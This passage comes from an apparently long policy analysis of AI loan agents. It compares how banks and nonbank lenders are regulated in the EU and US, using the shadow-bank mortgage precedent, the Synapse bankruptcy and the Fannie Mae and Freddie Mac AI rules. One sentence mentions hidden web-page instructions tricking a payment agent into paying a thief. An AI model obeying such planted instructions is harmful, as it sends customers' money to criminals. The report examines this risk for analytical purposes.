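| Bank with less than $30 billion in assets | Banking law, examiners, consumer law | Model risk guidance, unless the bank's exposure to model risk is significant |
| Vendor that sells lenders a finished agent | The lender's own duties, and the vendor's as provider under the AI Act | Direct supervision of the vendor, in most cases |
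| The customer | Payment law, the bank's login and fraud checks | Every check on the agent itself |

In a bank-fintech partnership, the bank makes the loan in its own name while the fintech finds the customers, runs the app and often makes the decision. US regulators hold the bank responsible for all of it. But a bank with 200 employees may be unable to test an agent that the fintech's engineers built, and the bank earns fees only if the programme goes ahead.

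The $30 billion threshold has limited bearing on agents because the guidance it affects excludes them. In the euro area, the ECB normally supervises banks directly if they are above €30 billion in size, but DORA and the AI Act apply to banks both above and below that size.

A lender that outsources work to a vendor is still legally responsible for it. But if 300 lenders buy the same agent, a single fault affects borrowers at all 300, and no lender's own tests would show how widely the fault had spread.

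### The loan agent at a nonbank

Suppose a company without a banking licence builds the same loan agent on the same rented model and lends to the same people in the euro area and the United States.

In the EU, an AI agent that assesses consumers' creditworthiness is high-risk whether a bank or another lender runs it, so both will have the same duties under the AI Act from December 2027. The required quality management system will be more work for a lender not covered by the governance rules in EU financial law, because it has to build the system from scratch. The GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions already apply to both. The EU's revised consumer credit directive also requires member states to register and supervise non-bank lenders.

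The main gap is in DORA, which covers banks, payment companies, investment firms and insurers, but not a company that only lends its investors' money, unless national law adds it. Such a lender therefore needs no tested plan for replacing its AI developer. If the developer had to withdraw the model for 19 days, as Anthropic did in June, applicants would have to wait or borrow elsewhere. That would do less harm than a bank outage, because the lender doesn't hold anyone's savings.

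In the United States, SR 26-2 applies only to banks, so a nonbank lender doesn't have to validate even the credit score its agent uses. Banks and nonbanks now face nearly the same requirements for the rest of the agent, because since April the guidance has not covered agents at banks either. The remaining difference is that a bank has an examiner who can demand a correction when the agent threatens the bank's finances.

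Loan applicants have much the same protection at a nonbank lender as at a large bank. Both must give specific reasons for refusing a loan, and a large bank's customers rely on the CFPB to enforce that duty, too. The CFPB can examine nonbank mortgage, payday and private student lenders of any size. Among nonbanks that make other consumer loans, it can examine only those it has singled out as risky and larger firms in markets it has defined by rule. It has not defined a market for ordinary personal loans. It can still sue a lender it cannot examine if that lender breaks the law.

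State regulators fill part of this gap because they license nonbank lenders and can examine and fine them. In late 2026, New York's regulators fined two mortgage companies, Rocket and Mr. Cooper, $6.75 million over cybersecurity failures, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Mortgage Brokers Adopt AI At Scale, But Execution Gap Emerges*. Rocket had repeatedly failed to report security incidents.

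A company deciding whether to lend as a bank or a nonbank would probably care more about capital than about AI rules. Under the EU's standard method, a bank must fund at least 6% of a typical consumer loan with its shareholders' money, or €480 of an €8,000 loan. If that money costs six percentage points a year more than borrowed money, the rule adds about €29 a year to the cost of the loan. Testing, contracts and documentation for the loan agent, assumed earlier to cost €300,000, come to about 59 cents per approved loan. Even a six-minute human review of every application adds only about €5. A nonbank doesn't save the full €29, because its funders will also require some shareholders' money, but saving a tenth of it would more than cover the 59 cents.

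Part of the risk can also return to the banks, which have lent more than $1 trillion to nonbank financial firms in the United States alone. Suppose a bank provides €85 of every €100 the company lends. If the agent accepted so many forged payslips that 20% of the money was lost, the company would lose its own €15 and the bank would lose €5 because of an agent it never tested. A careful bank can prevent this by making test results a condition of the credit line.

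### The precedent in US mortgages

The best-measured case of lending that moved away from banks is the US home loan market after the 2008 financial crisis. In *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks*, Buchak, Matvos and colleagues (2017) tried to separate the effect of regulation from that of technology. Shadow banks, which they define as lenders that don't take deposits, increased their share of new mortgages from about 30% in 2007 to 50% in 2015. Their share of loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which serve less creditworthy borrowers, rose from about 45% to 75%. Lenders that handled nearly the whole application online, such as Quicken Loans, grew from 3% of the market to 12%.

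The study first compared counties whose banks were more or less exposed to four new burdens: tighter capital requirements, less favourable treatment of the right to collect mortgage payments, lawsuits over earlier lending, and the closure of the Office of Thrift Supervision, a regulator with a lax reputation. For example, if the nonbank share had risen by 20 points in counties whose banks were short of capital and by 12 points elsewhere, the extra eight points would be the estimated effect of the capital rules, because national trends affected both groups of counties. In all four comparisons, banks lent less where they were more exposed, and nonbanks filled part of the gap.

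The closure of the thrift regulator is the closest parallel to stricter examination of AI. The OCC took over supervision of many of its lenders, and their lending shrank even though much of the law stayed the same. A stricter examiner can apparently reduce lending without a new rule.

To separate the causes of this growth, the researchers built a model in which banks, online nonbanks and other nonbanks compete for borrowers. When they held both the regulatory burden on banks and the quality of online lending at their 2008 levels, nonbanks' growth almost vanished. When they let only the regulatory burden change, nonbanks gained about 12 percentage points. When they let only the technology change, online lenders gained about 8.3 points, about two of them from other nonbanks, so nonbanks as a whole gained roughly six. About two points of the growth remained unexplained. Regulation therefore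 accounts for about 60% of the growth and technology for about 30%.

These percentages are less solid than the comparisons between counties. The model infers the regulatory burden from the market share banks lost after allowing for interest rates and service quality, so anything else that kept banks from lending would also count as regulation. The inferred burden does rise at about the time the new rules took hold, and it follows a path similar to the researchers' separate estimates for one of those rules, which partly answers this concern. An earlier draft by Buchak and colleagues put the split at about 55% and 35%, which gives an idea of how much it depends on modelling choices.

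The study gives reason to worry that rules on AI agents could push risk to less regulated firms, but its findings apply imperfectly to agents because the burdens it tested were far more expensive than paperwork on models. SR 11-7, published in April 2011, in the middle of the study period, was not one of the four burdens tested. US regulators have also been loosening the rules on banks' AI in 2026, which should slow any such shift if the study's reasoning holds.

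Buchak and colleagues also found no large bank that offered the kind of online mortgage Quicken did. Senior bankers attributed this to old computer systems and to fear of scrutiny after the "robo-signing" scandals, in which bank staff had signed foreclosure papers without reading them. This finding is less prominent but more relevant to agents, because a bank punished for robo-signing has an obvious reason to hesitate before letting an agent approve loans.

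Nonbanks could also grow so fast because they didn't need to keep the loans. They kept at most 7.5% of the mortgages they made and sold the rest, increasingly to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders. A later paper, *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2022), found that nonbanks replace banks in loans that are easy to sell but have limited room to do so when the lender must keep the loan. Fannie Mae doesn't buy unsecured personal loans, so the company with the loan agent would need private investors or bank credit and could not expand as easily as Quicken did.

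The researchers decline to call the shift harmful. A nonbank's failure doesn't put insured deposits at risk, but nonbanks rely heavily on government mortgage guarantees. Seru, one of the four, later argued that a rule's effects on banks and shadow banks should be studied together (Seru, 2019). A study like that of banks' AI rules would need to start before lenders settled into new habits.

### Synapse and the missing ledger

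The partner-bank route had its worst known failure in 2024, when Synapse, a software company that connected financial apps to banks, went bankrupt. No AI agent was involved. Money that customers paid into an app went to one of Synapse's partner banks, often into an account that pooled many customers' money. Synapse kept the ledger that showed how much belonged to each customer. Its platform at one point served around 120 fintech companies and 2 million active users, according to PYMNTS's *Trustee Report Sheds New Light on Synapse Bankruptcy*.

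Synapse filed for bankruptcy in April 2024, and the apps' customers soon lost access to their money. Fintech Business Weekly calculated a $46 million gap from early court filings, which indicated that Synapse's users were owed about $265 million while the banks held about $219 million. The court's trustee later reported a possible shortfall of $65 million to $96 million, according to PYMNTS's *Synapse Trustee McWilliams Details New Challenges in Latest Status Report*. The estimates differed because the banks' records and Synapse's didn't match. After one bank's reconciliation, a customer with $10,328 in an app learned that the bank would return $0.84, according to screenshots that Banking Dive obtained.

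Federal deposit insurance pays when a bank fails, and no bank had failed. S&P Global pointed out that Synapse was outside the bank regulators' jurisdiction. The bankruptcy judge said his team had contacted agencies to find any that "might have an interest in this problem". In August 2025, the CFPB sued Synapse so that it could compensate customers from a fund of penalties collected from other companies, according to PYMNTS's *Synapse Bankruptcy news and trends*. The agency has since allocated $46 million.

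The banks were always subject to supervision. In 2023, Federal Reserve examiners found that Evolve Bank & Trust, the partner bank at the centre of the dispute, managed the risks of its fintech partnerships poorly. But nobody used that finding to stop the activity in time, and the Federal Reserve announced its order against the bank only in June 2024, two months after Synapse's bankruptcy.

The same weakness could affect a fintech that runs a loan agent through a small bank. The bank pays out the money and must tell rejected applicants why they were refused, but the log with those reasons may exist only on the fintech's servers. If the fintech went bankrupt, the bank might be unable to explain the refusals or find the loans that the agent had based on misread payslips. The FDIC proposed in September 2024 that banks must have daily access to accurate records of who owns the money in pooled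 accounts. A bank could likewise ask its fintech partners for a nightly copy of the agent's log and compare it with the payments it made. It should also enforce the hourly payout limit in its own software and apply it to all its partners' agents combined, since five partners with a limit of €2 million each could otherwise pay out €10 million an hour.

### Nonbank lenders' agents in 2025 and 2026

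Nonbank lenders are adopting agents. Pennymac, a nonbank involved in $116 billion of US mortgages in 2024, bought a stake in the software company Vesta in 2025 (Inman, *Pennymac Takes A Stake In Vesta, Launches Non-QM Mortgage Products*, 2025). It wants Vesta's agents, by the end of 2027, to automate 80% of the tasks it has identified in making a loan, and conditional approval times have fallen by 40% to 80% (Blake, *AI Mortgage Tools Get $30M Boost Ahead of Compliance*, 2026). In June 2026 it also adopted voice agents from Amazon (Lee, *PennyMac jumps on voice agents with Amazon partnership*, 2026). Pennymac mostly buys loans that more than 770 other lenders make to its specifications, so its choices may influence much smaller firms.

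Vendors are selling mortgage agents with more autonomy. MAYA, an agent from the software company Tavant, can produce a pre-approval letter for a named home buyer after a single prompt from an estate agent, according to PYMNTS's *The Housing Market Hands More Decisions to AI* (2026). Tavant's platform serves more than 400,000 borrowers. In late 2026, CANDID launched an agent that can answer borrowers and send pre-approval letters without a loan officer's approval, though lenders control how much autonomy it has, according to National Mortgage Professional.

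These agents stop at a pre-approval letter or a conditional approval, so someone still has work to do before the loan is paid out. The hypothetical loan agent, by contrast, pays out by itself. The figures also come from companies with a commercial interest in them. Vesta's *Mortgage deserves a better LOS. We're building it* cites a 25% cut in Pennymac's operational cost per loan, but credits it to the new loan software and describes the agents as a source of further savings.

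Banks use agents in similar ways. TD, a Canadian bank with a large US business, has an agent that gathers missing documents and verifies data for mortgage applications, which takes 15 hours off a decision, according to *TD's new AI agent shaves 15 hours off mortgage decisions* (Crosman, 2026). ING also has mortgage agents. In the Cambridge survey, fintechs were barely ahead of traditional institutions in deploying agents.

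Nonbanks also seem to feel constrained by rules. In a September 2026 survey by the Mortgage Bankers Association, the consultancy BCG and an association of mortgage regulators, 59% of lenders named regulatory uncertainty as the main barrier to adopting AI, Blake reports. In the Cambridge survey, 23% of financial firms named law and regulation, although the questions differed. Nonbanks make most US mortgages, so many of the worried lenders are probably outside bank supervision. Many smaller lenders in the mortgage survey had no real-time monitoring for bias. A year earlier, an executive at a homebuilder's mortgage company explained why lenders hesitated to use AI, according to *Mortgage Lenders Slow on AI Adaptation It Seems* (Ivey, 2025).

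Official warnings mostly concern related risks. The International Monetary Fund warned in October 2024 that AI could shift trading towards hedge funds and other nonbanks, which would make it harder for authorities to monitor. The forecast didn't cover lending. In May 2024 the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which brings together US financial regulators, warned that nonbank mortgage companies, whatever software they use, depend on credit that can become unavailable in a crisis. It asked Congress for stronger powers over them.

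The evidence shows that nonbanks use agents and that an earlier round of regulation moved lending to them, but not that AI rules are now moving agents, or the loans they decide, out of banks. A researcher could test for this by repeating the county comparison. If banks' AI rules push lending away, nonbanks should gain most where local banks faced the strictest examiners. But the public data on US mortgages identify the lender and the neighbourhood, not whether an agent handled the application. Regulators could make the test possible by adding that item to the reporting form.

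### Agents that work for the customer

An agent can also act for the customer, outside any lender or bank. In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard announced systems that let an AI agent pay with a token, a substitute card number that the cardholder can restrict. In September 2025, OpenAI began letting some users buy from online shops inside ChatGPT, with the buyer confirming each order. These launches are poor evidence of how many people use such services or how much money agents move.

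A bank can't test, rank or shut down its customer's agent, and may not know that the customer has one. The AI Act doesn't list shopping or payment agents as high-risk. The bank can control only the payment itself. EU law generally requires two proofs of identity for an online payment and ties the approval to the amount and the recipient, so an agent can pay a new shop only if the customer approves that payment or an exemption applies. Exemptions that make agents more convenient also weaken the bank's control over payments.

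It is unclear who pays when an agent makes a mistake. Suppose a customer asks for one €90 concert ticket and the agent buys ten. In the EU, a bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, but this customer did authorise the agent to buy something. In the United States, the official commentary on Regulation E, the rule on electronic payments from bank accounts, says that a customer who gives someone a card and permission to use it bears the whole loss if that person exceeds the permission, unless the customer had already told the bank to stop accepting that person's payments. The commentary was written with people such as relatives and colleagues in mind, and it is unclear whether it covers software. Liability is harder to decide when hidden instructions on a web page trick the agent into paying a thief, because the thief never accesses the account.

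US supervision of the companies that might run such agents has weakened. In November 2024 the CFPB adopted a rule that would have let it examine the largest payment apps, but Congress repealed it in May 2025. State money transmission licences still apply to many of these companies, and firms with an EU payment licence fall under DORA.

Agents that move savings could drain a bank's deposits faster than EU liquidity rules assume. Suppose the invented bank has €20 billion in insured household deposits, and customers have told agents to move a tenth of it whenever a rival pays half a percentage point more. A rival's new rate could then draw out €2 billion in a few days without anyone breaking a rule or making a mistake. The rules generally assume that a bank loses about 5% of its most stable household deposits in a month of stress, which would be €1 billion here. The bank's fraud agent might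 also freeze the accounts, because thousands of customers sending most of their balance to new recipients within hours looks much like mass theft. Those customers would lose access to their money.

### Limits on the movement

The strongest reason to expect little risk to move to less regulated mortgage lenders is that Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, which buy the loans, have set their own AI rules. Freddie Mac's rules took effect on 3 March 2026, under its *Bulletin 2025-16* (2025), and Fannie Mae's took effect on 6 August. Each company's rules apply to every lender that sells to it, whether or not the lender is a bank. The rules also pass on to lenders expectations that the two companies' federal regulator had set for the companies in 2022, according to National Mortgage Professional's *AI Governance in Mortgage Banking*.

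Fannie Mae's *Governance framework on use of artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2026) requires lenders to have written policies, with a named owner who reviews them at least once a year, and to hold vendors to equally protective standards. Lenders must also disclose on request which AI they use, for what, and with what safeguards. Best Law Firms' *Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Set New AI Standards for Mortgage Lenders* notes that the rules cover both purchased tools and those built in-house, and apply to uses beyond the credit decision. Fannie Mae updated the framework on 21 October.

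Freddie Mac asks for more. According to Cooley's *Fannie Mae Issues AI/ML Governance Framework for Sellers and Servicers*, it wants senior managers to approve the policies, and it wants lenders to run internal and external audits and monitor for bias and declining performance. Lenders must also cover Freddie Mac's losses from their use of AI. A nonbank that sells to Freddie Mac therefore has firmer AI obligations than a bank does under SR 26-2, because the nonbank's are contractual.

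These duties would catch only some faults. The audits follow information security standards, so they are more likely to reveal a stolen password than a misread payslip, and neither company sets a maximum error rate. The duty to cover losses may have more effect. Lenders sell their mortgages after about 40 days on average, according to Buchak and colleagues. Without such a duty, a nonbank could pass on an agent's mistakes long before any borrower defaulted. But a lender can cover losses only as far as its own funds allow. When investors stopped buying riskier mortgages in 2007, many nonbank lenders went bankrupt or sold themselves to banks.

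Outside mortgages, much of the constraint on nonbank lenders comes from consumer law. Federal lending and consumer protection law has no general exception for AI, and Orrick's *Examining AI-Powered Mortgage Through the Lens of Federal Law* (2026) examines how it applies across the life of a loan. Banks also set requirements in their contracts with the fintechs that work through them and the vendors that sell to them. A vendor that wants banks as customers has to provide logs and test results, and will probably sell the same product to nonbanks, so strict rules for banks can improve the tools that other lenders use.

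Lighter supervision can also help when a small firm tries a new tool that a bank later adopts. A study of mortgages by Andreas Fuster and colleagues found that online lenders processed applications about 20% faster than others, without higher defaults. This is encouraging, but a person at the lender or at Fannie Mae could still question those loans, and the software didn't choose its own next steps. Trying an agent at a small firm is useful if the firm starts with a few small loans, can afford to lose the money, and tells others what went wrong. But nonbanks don't have to publish their failures, and one that hopes to sell its agent to banks has a reason to keep quiet about them. A bank that buys the agent should run its own 3,000 test applications, because the agent's good record comes from another firm's borrowers.
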